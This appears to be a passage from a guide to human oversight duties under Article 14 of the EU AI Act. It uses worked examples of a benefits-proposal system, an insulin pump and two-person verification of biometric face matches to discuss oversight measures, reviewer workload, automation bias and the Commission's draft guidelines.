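AESIA instead solves the problem by keeping a human in the loop. The system proposes the next dose, and the doctor validates or adjusts it using the patient's blood values before the patient refills the pump and takes the dose. Because the dose waits for the doctor, the patient's safety no longer depends on how fast the doctor reacts. This works well for a decision made at each refill, but a pump that adjusted its dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each patient, more than any clinic could supply. For such a pump, the doctor could approve a range in advance, and the built-in ceiling could enforce it between check-ups.

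An automatic ceiling by itself is better described as a safety feature than as human oversight, because it does not give anyone the abilities listed in Article 14(4). In the redesigned pump, human oversight consists of people setting the range, responding when the pump falls back, and noticing if it does so suspiciously often.

The draft standard has a heading on the "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters evidently expect such cases, which also arise with fast AI agents. The heading does not show what a provider should do instead. A provider can at least record the calculation and its consequence. Otherwise, an assessor who sees an alert, a trained nurse and a stop button may well conclude that the patient is safe.

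### Choosing a type of measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories, each with its own heading. The ordinary meaning of the terms is enough to show what each type can and cannot do.

In *retrospective review*, people examine outputs, usually a sample, after the system has produced or acted on them. This suits harms that develop slowly or can still be corrected. It can also reveal patterns that no single case shows. For example, a recruiter may find the score on one low-ranked CV defensible, while a reviewer who compares 300 of them may see that nearly everyone with a career break has lost points. But the review comes too late for applicants who have already been rejected, unless the employer reopens their cases.

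With *alert-triggered intervention*, the system runs until a signal calls a person in. This saves attention, and it suits faults that the software can recognise and that leave enough time to respond. Its main weakness is that the software can miss a fault. For example, a ranker that records an unfamiliar diploma as no diploma will not raise an alert, because nothing in its data looks wrong. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* points out that alerts and monitoring provide only the means, and that people must be ready to act on them.

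*Continuous monitoring* means a person watches the system while it runs. It makes sense when the signs of trouble are too varied for a fixed alarm to catch, and when harm would occur too soon for a later review to prevent it but slowly enough for a person to step in. It is expensive because the overseer can do little else, and long uneventful shifts weaken the self-control that Sterz and colleagues list as a condition for effective oversight.

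Most systems will need a combination of measures. For the CV ranker, a provider might use alerts to catch unreadable files and a monthly review of a sample of cases to catch errors that raise no alert. At least part of the sample should be random, because reviewers who look only at flagged cases won't see the errors in unflagged ones.

AESIA usually recommends that a person approve every output of a high-risk system before it takes effect, but none of the three headings names this arrangement, and it is unclear whether it belongs under one of them. Many people use "human on the loop" to mean watching a system live, but AESIA uses it to mean intervening after a fully automated action, with the possibility of reversing it, which is closer to retrospective review. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk uses, because the effect on people's rights may be hard to undo. Because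 the labels are confusing, a provider does better to write down who sees what, and when, than to rely on them.

#### The aid applications

The difficulty in the aid case is the volume of proposals. A family can usually wait a few days for a decision, and AESIA gives this lack of urgency as one reason for having an official validate each proposal individually. But AESIA also says that volume often makes it impossible for a human to approve every action.

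Suppose that 400 applications arrive each day and a proper review takes 6 minutes, for a total of 40 hours of work a day. The office's two reviewers can spend 14 hours a day on this between them, or 2.1 minutes per application. At that pace they can perhaps check that the form is complete and the amount looks normal, but they cannot compare the proposal with the family's income and needs, which is the purpose of the review.

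On paper, this office has a human in the loop for every decision. The law firm DLA Piper warns that in high-volume environments, a decision-support tool can become a de facto decision-making engine unnoticed. The draft standard lists "Overload and conflict" as a risk management matter, so a provider should probably treat the workload as part of the risk rather than leave it to the customer.

Letting the files wait is no solution. At 6 minutes each, two reviewers can finish 140 a day, so the backlog grows by 260 a day and reaches 5,200 after twenty working days. Families who need the money would then suffer from the delay instead of from the errors. There are better options:

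- **More reviewers.** At seven hours each, the office needs six people to give every file its 6 minutes.
- **A faster review.** If the screen set the family's income next to the proposed amount and highlighted what the system had ignored, a proper review might take 4 minutes. The office would then need just under 27 hours a day, or four reviewers. With only two, the review would have to shrink by about two-thirds, which no screen is likely to achieve.
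- **Full review of some files and a sample of the rest.** If the system proposes to refuse 100 of the 400 applications, reading all of these takes 10 hours. The remaining 4 hours are enough for a random sample of 40 of the 300 proposed awards.

The third option works with the existing staff and focuses their time on the cases where a mistake is likely to do the most harm. But the office would pay 260 awards a day that nobody had read. Some would be too low, and a family that receives too little may be in as much trouble as one that receives nothing. The option also departs from AESIA's recommendation, and because those awards would be fully automated decisions, the office would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The office could catch some of the underpayments by sending unusually low awards to full review as well, but the sample would then have to be smaller.

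When a family's livelihood depends on the decision, six reviewers are the safer choice, and sampling is a defensible second best if the office can show a legal basis for it. Keeping two reviewers and recording all 400 files as "reviewed" is the worst design, because it produces an approval for every file and hides that hardly anyone has checked them.

### What the overseer must be able to do

When an overseer spots an error in time, the system has to let them correct it. The draft has separate headings for four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three come from Article 14(4)(d) and the last from point (e). In ordinary language, disregarding an output means deciding without it, overriding it means replacing it with another decision, and reversing it means undoing an effect it has already had.

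| Function | Aid applications | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The official works out the amount from the file, without the proposal | The doctor works out the dose without the proposal |
| Override | The official replaces the proposed amount | The doctor changes the dose before the patient takes it |
| Reverse | The office reopens a refusal and pays the arrears | Not possible once the insulin is in the body |
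| Safe state | No more decisions go out, and staff handle urgent cases by hand | The pump falls back to a low rate that the doctor has approved |

Treating the functions separately helps because a system may offer one and lack another. Many programs let a user change a proposal, which is an override, but cannot recall a letter or a payment. The provider of the aid system should check what happens to a refusal that the software has already sent to the payments department. If an official changes the decision but the payments department's program still holds the old one, the official only appears to control the outcome.

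The table also shows how the functions depend on timing. Because nobody can reverse an insulin dose, all the protection has to come before or during it. The aid office can reverse a refusal, so it can rely more on later review, but only up to a point, because back payments come too late for a family that has already lost its home.

AESIA adds two requirements that apply whichever arrangement a deployer uses. The system must have a mechanism that deactivates it immediately, and it must record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. If the program stores only the final amount, nobody can later tell how often officials changed its proposals.

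### Who carries the measure out

Providers have good reasons to build in whatever oversight measures the software can carry out reliably, although Article 14(3) does not rank built-in measures above those left to the deployer. The provider can test a built-in measure before sale, and the measure works at any hour, regardless of how many staff the deployer can afford. The insulin ceiling should be built in because the harm would occur before staff following any hospital procedure could respond.

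Some measures can only come from the deployer. A software company cannot hire reviewers for a public office or give its officials authority to depart from the system's proposals. It may also know too little about the office where the system will be used. For example, a rule that two officials must approve each refusal could be sensible in a large city but impossible in a village with one official.

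The draft standard has a heading on the conditions for measures that the deployer carries out, followed by one on "Limitations on residual risk". This order suggests that a provider may leave only a limited amount of risk for the deployer's procedures to handle. Such a rule would be sensible, because without it a provider could sell a dangerous product and list a dozen tasks for the deployer that are each reasonable, but that no real organisation would carry out together every day.

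AESIA divides the work a little differently, leaving the deployer to determine how much autonomy the system has and asking the provider to supply the technical mechanisms for each level. This makes use of the deployer's knowledge of its own work, but it is in tension with Article 14(3), which requires the provider to identify the measures before sale. The two are compatible if the deployer chooses among arrangements that the provider has designed and tested the system for. If an aid office bought a system designed for staff to approve each decision, and then let it pay or refuse aid by itself, the office would be acting outside the instructions for use.

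A built-in feature that supports a human procedure is often the best solution. Each morning, the office could enter its reviewers' available hours into the aid system, which would release only as many files as they can read at 6 minutes each. With 14 hours available, it would release 140. The other 260 would stay visible in the queue, and the manager would have to find more staff or openly change the procedure. The provider still would not control staffing, but the feature would make it harder to conceal a shortage by approving files quickly.

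### Writing the instructions for use

The last step is to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13(3)(d), the description must include the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. Deployers, such as an office or hospital, must follow these instructions, so a vague description leaves their duties unclear.

If the aid office is told only that "a qualified person should review all decisions", it does not know what qualifies a person, what the review consists of or how long it takes. A useful instruction would state that the reviewer compares the proposed amount with the family's income and needs, that this takes about 6 minutes, and that 400 files a day therefore require 40 hours of reviewers' time. It would also cover how to change an amount, how to recall a refusal after it has left the system, and when to stop using the system,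 for example if reviewers find the same error in the files of several similar families.

The pump's instructions should state the dose ceiling and who may change it, what the pump does when readings are implausible, and how long a patient can safely remain at the low rate. They should also make clear that the alert will not prevent a sudden overdose. A hospital that believed otherwise might employ a night nurse to watch for alerts and feel safe enough to set the ceiling too high.

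AESIA similarly divides the documentation between provider and deployer. The provider writes manuals on the mechanisms that support each level of autonomy and on how to interrupt the system. The deployer documents which level it uses and the corresponding procedure. The draft standard has headings for instructions for use, technical documentation, and training material for overseers, whom it calls "designated persons". A nurse needs to know what to do when the pump falls back to its low rate. An assessor also needs to see the comparison of 140 seconds with 60, so the reasons for rejecting a measure belong in the technical documentation.

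These figures go out of date. The draft has a heading on the "Review of oversight assignments", and AESIA asks for special attention whenever new data or a new version of the model goes into the system. Changes at the deployer matter just as much. If applications rise from 400 to 600 a day, proper review takes 60 hours a day, and an office with six reviewers needs three more. The instructions should state the largest workload the provider designed the arrangement for, so that the office can tell when it exceeds that limit.

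## When human evaluation counts as an oversight measure

Human evaluation counts as an oversight measure under Article 14 only if it can protect people while the system is in use. Suppose the provider of the aid system pays forty people to score a set of its proposals before release, and they find 95% correct. If the office then receives 400 applications a day, the system will make about 20 wrong proposals a day, and the raters will not see any of them.

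### A five-part test

Article 14 does not mention evaluation, and the Act has no official test for which kinds of it count. The five conditions below are a reading of the article's wording in the European Commission's consolidated text, and a court or authority could draw the lines differently. On this reading, a person's evaluation is an oversight measure if it meets all five:

1. It happens while the system is in use. Paragraph 1 is about what people can do "during the period in which they are in use".
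2. The deployer has assigned it to that person. Paragraph 4 refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and Article 26(2) makes the deployer assign them. If an accountant in the payments department happens to notice an absurd amount and phones the office, the family is lucky, but the office cannot count on it.
3. The person has the abilities in paragraph 4, such as interpreting the output and deciding against it. These apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and since the paragraph uses the plural "persons", a team can probably share them.
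4. The verdict can change the outcome, either before harm occurs or while someone can still undo it. Point (d) covers both cases, because it lists reversing an output as well as disregarding or overriding it.
5. It answers a named risk. Paragraph 2 gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks, and paragraph 3 requires measures to be commensurate with them. Nobody can judge whether a measure is commensurate with a risk that nobody has written down.

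The condition about a named risk has the least support in the Act. The Act does not require a provider to match each measure to a risk, and under point (a) of paragraph 4, overseers are expected to deal with "unexpected performance", which a provider cannot list in advance. But a provider can name a risk without predicting every fault. If the named risk is "wrong amounts for unusual households", for example, a reviewer knows where to look, and the description also covers errors that the provider has not thought of.

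The verdict only has to be able to change the outcome. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches carefully and leaves a good output alone is still doing much of what effective oversight consists of, because they would have stopped a bad one. A low number of interventions therefore does not show whether the overseer is idle or alert.

### Six kinds of human work

The table applies the test to six groups of people who might appear in the aid system's compliance file. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail. Test users try out the screens before launch. The clerk is the official who must approve each proposal before it takes effect.

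| Who evaluates | In use? | Assigned as oversight? | Has the abilities? | Can change the outcome? | Named risk? | Oversight measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters before release | No | No | In part | No | Often | No |
| Red-teamers before release | No | No | In part | No | Often | No |
| Test users before release | No | No | In part | No | Sometimes | No |
| Clerk approving each case | Yes | If the office does so | With enough time, information and authority | Yes, beforehand | If the clerk checks for it | Yes, if every condition holds, though some dispute this |
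| Reviewer sampling past decisions | Yes | If the office does so | With access to the full file | If they can reopen cases or stop the system | If the review targets it | Yes, if every condition holds |
| Appeals officer | Yes | Rarely | Often not | Yes, for those who appeal | Rarely | Usually not |

#### Before release

An oversight measure has to help somebody oversee the system in use, or Article 14(1) would have no effect. Article 14(3) refers to measures that the provider identifies before the system reaches the market, but only the identification has to happen by then, so this wording does not make the work of raters and red-teamers count as oversight. Article 2(8) also puts most of this work outside the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before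 a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The raters' work still matters. If they find that the system often ignores high housing costs, the provider should first try to fix the fault. If some errors remain, the provider can design a measure to address them, such as a warning to the clerk when rent exceeds half of a family's income. The warning and the clerk's check are part of human oversight, while the raters' scores belong with the evidence on accuracy and risk management, where they help explain why the provider chose that measure.

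Red-teaming a system after deployment does not by itself count as oversight. If red-teamers attack the live system with invented applications, no real family's aid depends on what they find. They become part of oversight only if the office has assigned them that role and they can either stop the system or reach someone who will.

Another name that can mislead is "Human-on-the-Bridge", which *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses for a role in testing AI agents. An expert sets the goals, scoring rules and difficult scenarios. Software then runs the trials without the expert intervening in each exchange, because it would cost too much for experts to read every transcript of every version. The name sounds like a human on the loop, but the role produces evidence before deployment. The doctor who sets the insulin pump's dose range also works in advance, but the range limits what the pump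 does to a real patient, and the doctor can revise it at the next check-up.

#### After the decision

Sampled review can be oversight, but it is easy to overestimate how many people it helps. Suppose the system proposes 300 awards in a day, 15 of them are wrong, and a reviewer reads a random 40 after payment. On average, the sample will contain 2 of the 15 errors, and the reviewer can reopen those cases and pay the arrears. The other 13 families benefit only if someone follows up on the 2 errors by searching for similar cases, and future applicants benefit only if someone corrects or stops the system. If the reviewer can only put the errors in a quarterly report, the review provides evidence about the system but is not oversight.

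Baum and Laux are stricter about timing. They argue that periodic review can influence later decisions, but not one that has already taken effect. If the office holds all its decisions until a weekly review, however, the reviewer still acts in time, because Baum and Laux require only that a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that is. Article 14 seems to go a little further by including the power to "reverse" an output. The overseer can therefore still act on an award that the office can correct next week, at least if the family can manage until then.

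An appeals officer has the power to change decisions but usually lacks the other things oversight requires. The office appointed the officer to hear complaints, perhaps long before it bought any software, and the officer may not know that a system proposed the refusal. Appeals also miss people who don't complain. If the office wrongly refuses ten families and three appeal, the officer can help at most three. The office can turn appeals into an oversight measure by formally assigning the task, training the officer in how the system fails, showing them its proposals, and giving them direct contact with someone who can halt it. Even then, the office needs another measure to cover the seven families who did not appeal.

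### Holding both roles in a real-world test

When an AI system is tested on real people, the same person may have to produce evidence and protect those affected. The Act calls such tests "testing in real-world conditions" and defines them as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*).

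Article 60 sets the conditions for tests outside a regulatory sandbox. Among other things, the market surveillance authority must approve the provider's test plan (silence for 30 days generally counts as approval), and the people tested must normally give informed consent. A test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Two conditions concern oversight. Article 60(4)(j) requires the provider and any participating deployers to oversee the test effectively, through people who are "suitably qualified in the relevant field" and have the capacity, training and authority their tasks require. Article 60(4)(k) requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded.

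Suppose the aid office tries out the new system for three months. For each family that consents, an experienced official works out the amount from the file, looks at the system's proposal, records both figures, and sends the family the correct one. The record shows how often the system is wrong, and the correction stops its errors from harming anyone. The European Commission's *Recital 141* supports this double role because it calls for "effective oversight by competent personnel involved in the real world testing", which means the overseers can be part of the test team.

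Article 60's wording differs slightly from the rules for ordinary use in Article 26(2), which require competence, training, authority and support. Article 60 replaces competence with "capacity", adds the qualification in the relevant field, and leaves out support. It does not specify whether the relevant field is benefits law or AI, so the safest arrangement is for the office to supply someone who knows benefits law and the provider someone who knows AI. Point (k) also lacks the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". Taken literally, it would be hard to satisfy for a pump that injects insulin by itself, since nobody can take the dose back.

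A real-world test does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, provided it meets all these conditions. A provider that tests without qualified overseers may therefore have put a high-risk system into service without meeting the requirements for such systems.

The Digital Omnibus extended Article 60 from Annex III uses to products in Section A of Annex I, and added Article 60a for products in Section B. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, member states may allow real-world tests of Section B products to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15. These tests may therefore cover human oversight under Article 14. If the provider tests whether an ordinary clerk catches the system's errors, somebody else has to catch the ones the clerk misses.

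The two roles can also conflict. A project manager who needs three full months of data has a reason to continue the test after the first worrying results. Article 60 requires the provider to act at once after a serious incident and, if it cannot, to suspend or end the test. For less serious problems, the plan should state in advance what will stop the test, such as five underpayments in a week, and give the decision to someone whose job does not depend on the results.

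### Whether the person who decides can also oversee

The hardest case in the table is the clerk who approves every proposal. Baum and Laux argue that this is not in itself oversight, although many compliance files treat it as the model example of human oversight.

Their argument depends on what happens when the person does nothing. In the aid office, no decision takes effect until the clerk clicks "approve", so the files wait if the clerk goes home ill. Baum and Laux call this person a "gate" and the role *constitutive*, because the decision cannot come about without it. If the office changes a setting so that every proposal takes effect at 5 p.m. unless the clerk blocks it, 400 decisions go out even if the clerk has gone home ill. The clerk is now a "switch" with a *corrective* role, able to step in and change a process that otherwise runs without them. Baum and Laux see the move from approval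 to veto as a change in kind, whereas an influential scale of automation levels treats it as one more step towards machine autonomy.

Baum and Laux define oversight as a corrective role. An overseer is prepared for the task, can consciously monitor the system, and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. The overseer stands outside the chain that normally leads to a decision and does not have to take part in every decision. A clerk who must act before anything happens is inside the chain, so they would be checking a process that includes their own work. Baum and Laux expect this to cause conflicts of interest and to make automation bias more likely.

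In the aid office, the new setting makes the clerk a possible overseer but leaves the families less safe on any day the clerk is away. Baum and Laux claim that a well-prepared person with a veto can do more good than one who approves everything without thinking, which is surely true, but they do not claim that a veto always protects people better than an approval.

#### What the text of Article 14 supports

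Several parts of Article 14 count against excluding the clerk. Paragraph 4(b), on automation bias, specifically mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". The obvious reading is that the person who reads the recommendation and decides is also the overseer whom the Act is meant to protect from relying on it too much.

Point (b) can also be read another way, because it does not specify whose tendency to over-rely the overseer must be aware of. The overseer might be a supervisor who watches for over-reliance among the clerks. That would fit Baum and Laux's account, and it is good practice anyway. Point (d) is harder to read this way, because the person who needs to be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation" is the one deciding a case with a recommendation on the screen.

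Paragraph 5 is even stronger evidence that a gate can be part of oversight. Under it, the oversight measures in paragraph 3 must ensure that two people confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. Those two people are gates in Baum and Laux's sense, so it would be strange if a gate could be part of oversight for face recognition but never for public aid.

Much of the disagreement also depends on which process the person is supposed to be outside. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be a gate for one part of a system and a switch for another, depending on how one divides the system. In their example, a car's driver must confirm lane changes but can only override the choice of route. If the process is the office's decision about a family, the clerk is part of it. If it is the software's calculation of an amount, the software finishes that without the clerk, who then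 corrects the result. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the *system*, which favours the second, narrower description. Baum and Laux also say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so their account can be useful without being the legal definition.

#### What follows for the clerk

On the better reading of Article 14, a clerk who approves each case can also be an overseer, but approving cases does not by itself count as oversight. The clerk decides a case by working out what the family should receive, and oversees the system by noticing when it has misread the rent, correcting the amount, and telling someone if it keeps happening. The office has to assign the clerk this oversight and make it possible. A clerk who has 2.1 minutes per file cannot properly decide the case or oversee the system.

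An office that relies on clerks alone will also miss patterns. Suppose the system ignores a disability supplement in 2% of files, and two clerks together read 140 files a day. They will see about three of the affected files daily. Each clerk will correct one or two and take them for isolated slips. Someone should review all the corrections together. That person counts as an overseer under any definition, provided they can have the system corrected or stopped.

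With that addition, the dispute has little practical importance unless the clerk's approval is the only oversight measure in the file. In that case, an assessor who follows Baum and Laux would find no oversight, while one who follows the text of points (b) and (d) would ask for proof that the clerk really checks.

### Why a human in the loop does not change the risk class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid Article 14 by adding a human approval step and presenting its system as advisory. For the uses listed in Annex III, classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Adding a person does not change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The draft treats human oversight as a requirement that high-risk systems must meet. If oversight also removed a system from the high-risk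 class, a provider could add a reviewer and avoid the duty to make sure the reviewer could oversee the system effectively.

Summaries of the draft probably differ because its next paragraph adds a qualification. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class, and the draft says that the type and degree of human involvement may matter there. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is narrow and procedural, preparatory, or limited to improving work that a person has already finished. The draft adds that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

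Under the draft guidelines, a human in the loop never takes a system out of the high-risk class, but can be evidence of how little the system does. The law firm Freshfields and the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) report both points, while Arthur Cox reports only the first. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) has a softer heading, that human involvement "does not automatically exclude" a high-risk classification, which could suggest that it sometimes does.

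Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of them in early December.

#### The four ways out

The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four grounds for the exemption. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The draft interprets all four narrowly. None of them exempts a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or economic situation.

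The aid system's main function, proposing an amount, does not count as preparatory. Under the draft, software that gives an official references to the relevant law can count as preparatory because it does not evaluate the case. Software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role in the assessment, so it does not qualify. A proposed amount is a specific recommendation, no matter how many officials approve it afterwards. The system probably also profiles the families, because it evaluates their economic situation. Dividing it into several small tools would not help, because under the draft, tools are assessed together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

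#### "Proper human review" in Article 6(3)(c)

The ground for detecting patterns or deviations is the only one that mentions human review. The system must not be meant to replace or influence, "without proper human review", an assessment that a person has already completed. The draft allows such a system a more substantive role than systems under the other grounds, within three limits. First, a person must have already completed the assessment. Second, the system may only compare that assessment with earlier ones, and must not derive criteria from the earlier ones and propose a new result. Third, a proper human review must take place before the comparison influences the assessment.

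The Commission takes "proper" to mean that the review is meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer considers the system's finding together with everything that went into the original assessment. The system must give the reviewer information about the discrepancy, since a flag alone does not provide enough information for the review.

Suppose an official refuses a family's application for aid without using any software. At the end of the month, a tool flags the refusal because the office granted aid in nine out of ten similar cases, and it lists how this case differs. A reviewer reopens the file, reads the official's reasons, finds that the family owns a second home, and upholds the refusal. If the reviewer had reversed it merely because the tool flagged it, the review would not have been proper. If the tool had also proposed an award of 310 euros, it would have done more than compare decisions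 and would no longer qualify for exemption on this ground.

The reviewer in this example needs much the same abilities as an overseer, but Article 14 does not apply to an exempt system, and the review is part of the reason the tool is exempt. The provider has to document that reasoning before marketing the tool and has to register the system. The provider should therefore describe the review in the intended purpose rather than rely on customers to arrange it. A tool of this kind also cannot be exempt if it profiles staff. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

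### Where the two roles get in each other's way

When one person both guards against errors and supplies evidence about them, each job can damage the other. Baum and Laux warn of this on conceptual grounds and do not measure the damage. The examples below show how this damage could arise in the aid office.

#### Overrides as ground truth

Offices often log how many proposals their staff change, and it is tempting to treat the final decisions as ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which to measure the system. Suppose the system makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. The clerks notice 20 of these and correct them, and change nothing else. The log then shows 20 changes, so the system appears to be wrong 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%:

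*apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors the clerks catch = 10% × 20% = 2%*

The system therefore looks better the less attention the clerks pay. If they caught 90 of the 100 errors, its apparent error rate would rise to 9%, and if they approved everything unread, the rate would fall to zero. The problem gets worse if the provider trains the next version on the final decisions, because the 80 errors the clerks missed enter the training data as correct answers.

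The remedy is to have other people judge a random sample that includes unchanged cases, without seeing the proposal or the clerk's decision. In a sample of 200, they should find about 20 wrong proposals, of which the clerks will have corrected about 4. This gives a rough estimate of the system's error rate and the clerks' catch rate. The log of overrides is still useful for identifying the kinds of error that occur, but not for counting them.

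#### Seeing the answer first

A reviewer who sees "180 euros" before opening the file is likely to look for reasons why 180 is right. Baum and Laux cite Green and Chen's finding that showing people an algorithm's risk assessment can change their decisions and sometimes make those decisions worse or less fair. Agreement between reviewer and system then can't serve as evidence, because the reviewer may only have followed the system. The problem is harder to avoid in oversight, because an overseer has to see the output at some point to interpret or override it.

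So the reviewer should work out an amount from the file and enter it before seeing the proposal. If the two differ, the screen should show the difference and prompt the reviewer for a reason. This resembles Baum and Laux's suggestion that systems should reveal any disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark.

Working in this order takes longer, but an office can do it for some of the files. Suppose a blind review takes 8 minutes and an ordinary one takes 6. If two clerks have 14 hours a day between them, they can do 15 blind reviews in 2 hours and 120 ordinary ones in the remaining 12. The office completes 135 files a day instead of 140, which seems a reasonable reduction in exchange for 15 independent judgements.

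Hiding the answer may not be enough for people who have used the system for years. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who, over a long time working with software that predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate, gradually comes to assess danger the way the software does, even when overriding an alert. An experienced aid clerk may likewise come to miss whatever the system misses. At least some of the people who judge the sample should therefore not work with the system every day.

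#### Grading one's own oversight

If an office asks its clerks or their manager whether the clerks are good overseers, the answer may be wrong. Even honest clerks can misjudge their own work, because the errors they missed looked right to them. A manager whose own target is 140 files a day may also be reluctant to find that the reviews are too shallow, because that would mean the target is too high.

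Baum and Laux propose dividing oversight into layers, with different people at different levels of the organisation. The first layer checks individual decisions, the second looks at patterns across many decisions, and the third verifies that the organisation follows the law and its own rules. The clerks can stay in the first layer as long as somebody independent of them works in the others. In a large city, that person could be an internal auditor who reports to the head of the authority rather than to the clerks' manager.

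A village with only one official cannot staff the other layers. Subject to data protection rules, it could exchange a random sample of files with a neighbouring village each month so that each official checks the other's decisions. Officials who know each other may hesitate to criticise each other's decisions, and if both use the same software, they may miss the same errors, so an outsider should occasionally review some of the files.

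## Two-person verification of biometric matches

Article 14(5) makes human evaluation the safeguard for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a football club takes a face from CCTV footage of a fight in its stadium and, assuming data protection law allows this, compares it with a database of 50,000 ticket holders. If the software returns the wrong man's name and nobody notices, the club bans an innocent fan.

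### Which systems the rule covers

Paragraph 5 applies to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls under this point if it identifies people from biometric data such as their face, voice or gait, does so without their active involvement, and compares that data with a reference database. The stadium search meets all three conditions. The user does not have to be a public authority, so a broadcaster that searches its archive for a politician's face is covered too.

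The two-person verification requirement applies to a passport gate that checks a traveller's face against a criminal database, but not to one that only compares the face with the photo in the passport's chip, because that comparison only confirms a claimed identity.

The active-involvement condition has odd results. Under the draft, a camera at the stadium entrance that checks fans against a list of banned people falls outside point 1(a), because the fans knowingly step in front of it. Paragraph 5 therefore requires two people to check a match that identifies a man after the fight but does not require anyone to check a match used to turn him away at the gate, even though a lookalike could cause a false match in either case.

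### What "separately verified and confirmed" requires

The Act does not define "separately". At a minimum, both people have to compare the faces themselves, so a manager who only countersigns a colleague's report has not verified the match. It is less clear whether the second person may know the first person's verdict.

Under *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording both checks in the system's logs may be enough. The recital does not settle how independent the two judgements must be. But "separately" would add little if the second person could follow the first, and Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, so the better reading is that each person reaches a verdict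 before learning the other's.

Both people need competence, training and authority, including the authority to reject a match. If a junior employee cannot contradict the head of security, the club effectively has only one reviewer.

The provider's measures must "ensure" that the deployer does not act on a match before two people have confirmed it, so an instruction in the manual is unlikely to be enough. The software could withhold the ticket holder's name until both have confirmed the match from their own accounts.

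### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often the two make the same mistake:

*share of false matches both confirm = share the first confirms × share of those the second also confirms*

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches (20% × 20%). If the second reviewer also wrongly confirms 60% of the false matches that the first confirmed, both will confirm 12% (20% × 60%), three times as many.

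The second reviewer also rejects some correct matches. If each reviewer independently confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm 90% × 90% = 81%. The club would miss 19 of every 100 offenders the system correctly identified, compared with 10 with one reviewer.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 matches, of which 900 are false and 100 true. The last row shows the results if the club asks a third person whenever the first two disagree. Paragraph 5 requires "at least two" people to confirm, so on a literal reading it allows this procedure.

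| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| Two, with independent errors | 36 | 81 | 31% |
| Two, the second repeating 60% of the first's errors | 108 | 81 to 90 | 55–57% |
| Two out of three, with independent errors | 94 | 97 | 49% |

The tie-breaker recovers nearly all the true matches, but it lets through more than twice as many false ones as two independent reviewers do. A club about to ban people should reject a match when the reviewers disagree, or look for other evidence. Even in the best row, almost a third of the confirmed matches are wrong, because the system produced so many false ones.

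### Why the first verdict should be hidden

The difference between 36 and 108 false confirmations is the reason for hiding the first verdict. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants were more likely to call two faces a match if a human or computer partner had already done so, even when the partner was wrong. In another experiment, people followed an algorithm's on-screen labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Telling the second reviewer to disregard the first verdict is therefore a weak safeguard, so the software should hide that verdict until the second reviewer has entered their own.

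A second reviewer who can't see the first reviewer's answer will probably confirm fewer true matches, up to 9 fewer per 100 in the example. For a ban, that seems acceptable in order to avoid up to 72 false confirmations.

Hiding the verdict won't make the errors fully independent, because both reviewers look at the same two faces. Suppose half the false matches are easy to spot and each reviewer confirms 5% of them, while the other half are close lookalikes and each confirms 35%. Each reviewer still confirms 20% on average. Even if neither influences the other, both confirm 0.25% of the easy pairs and 12.25% of the lookalikes, or 6.25% overall. So 4% is too low for reviewers who find the same faces difficult.

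Both reviewers also know that the algorithm proposed the match, because they are shown only pairs it has proposed. The club could mix in pairs that the system had rejected, so that reviewers could not tell from seeing a pair whether the algorithm had matched it, but this would take more of their time.

### How accurately people match unfamiliar faces

An error rate of 20% is realistic. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of judgements about unfamiliar faces wrong, depending on the test.

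The newest experiment deals directly with algorithms' errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people whom a commercial algorithm could mistake for one another, and three pairs that showed the same person. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict.

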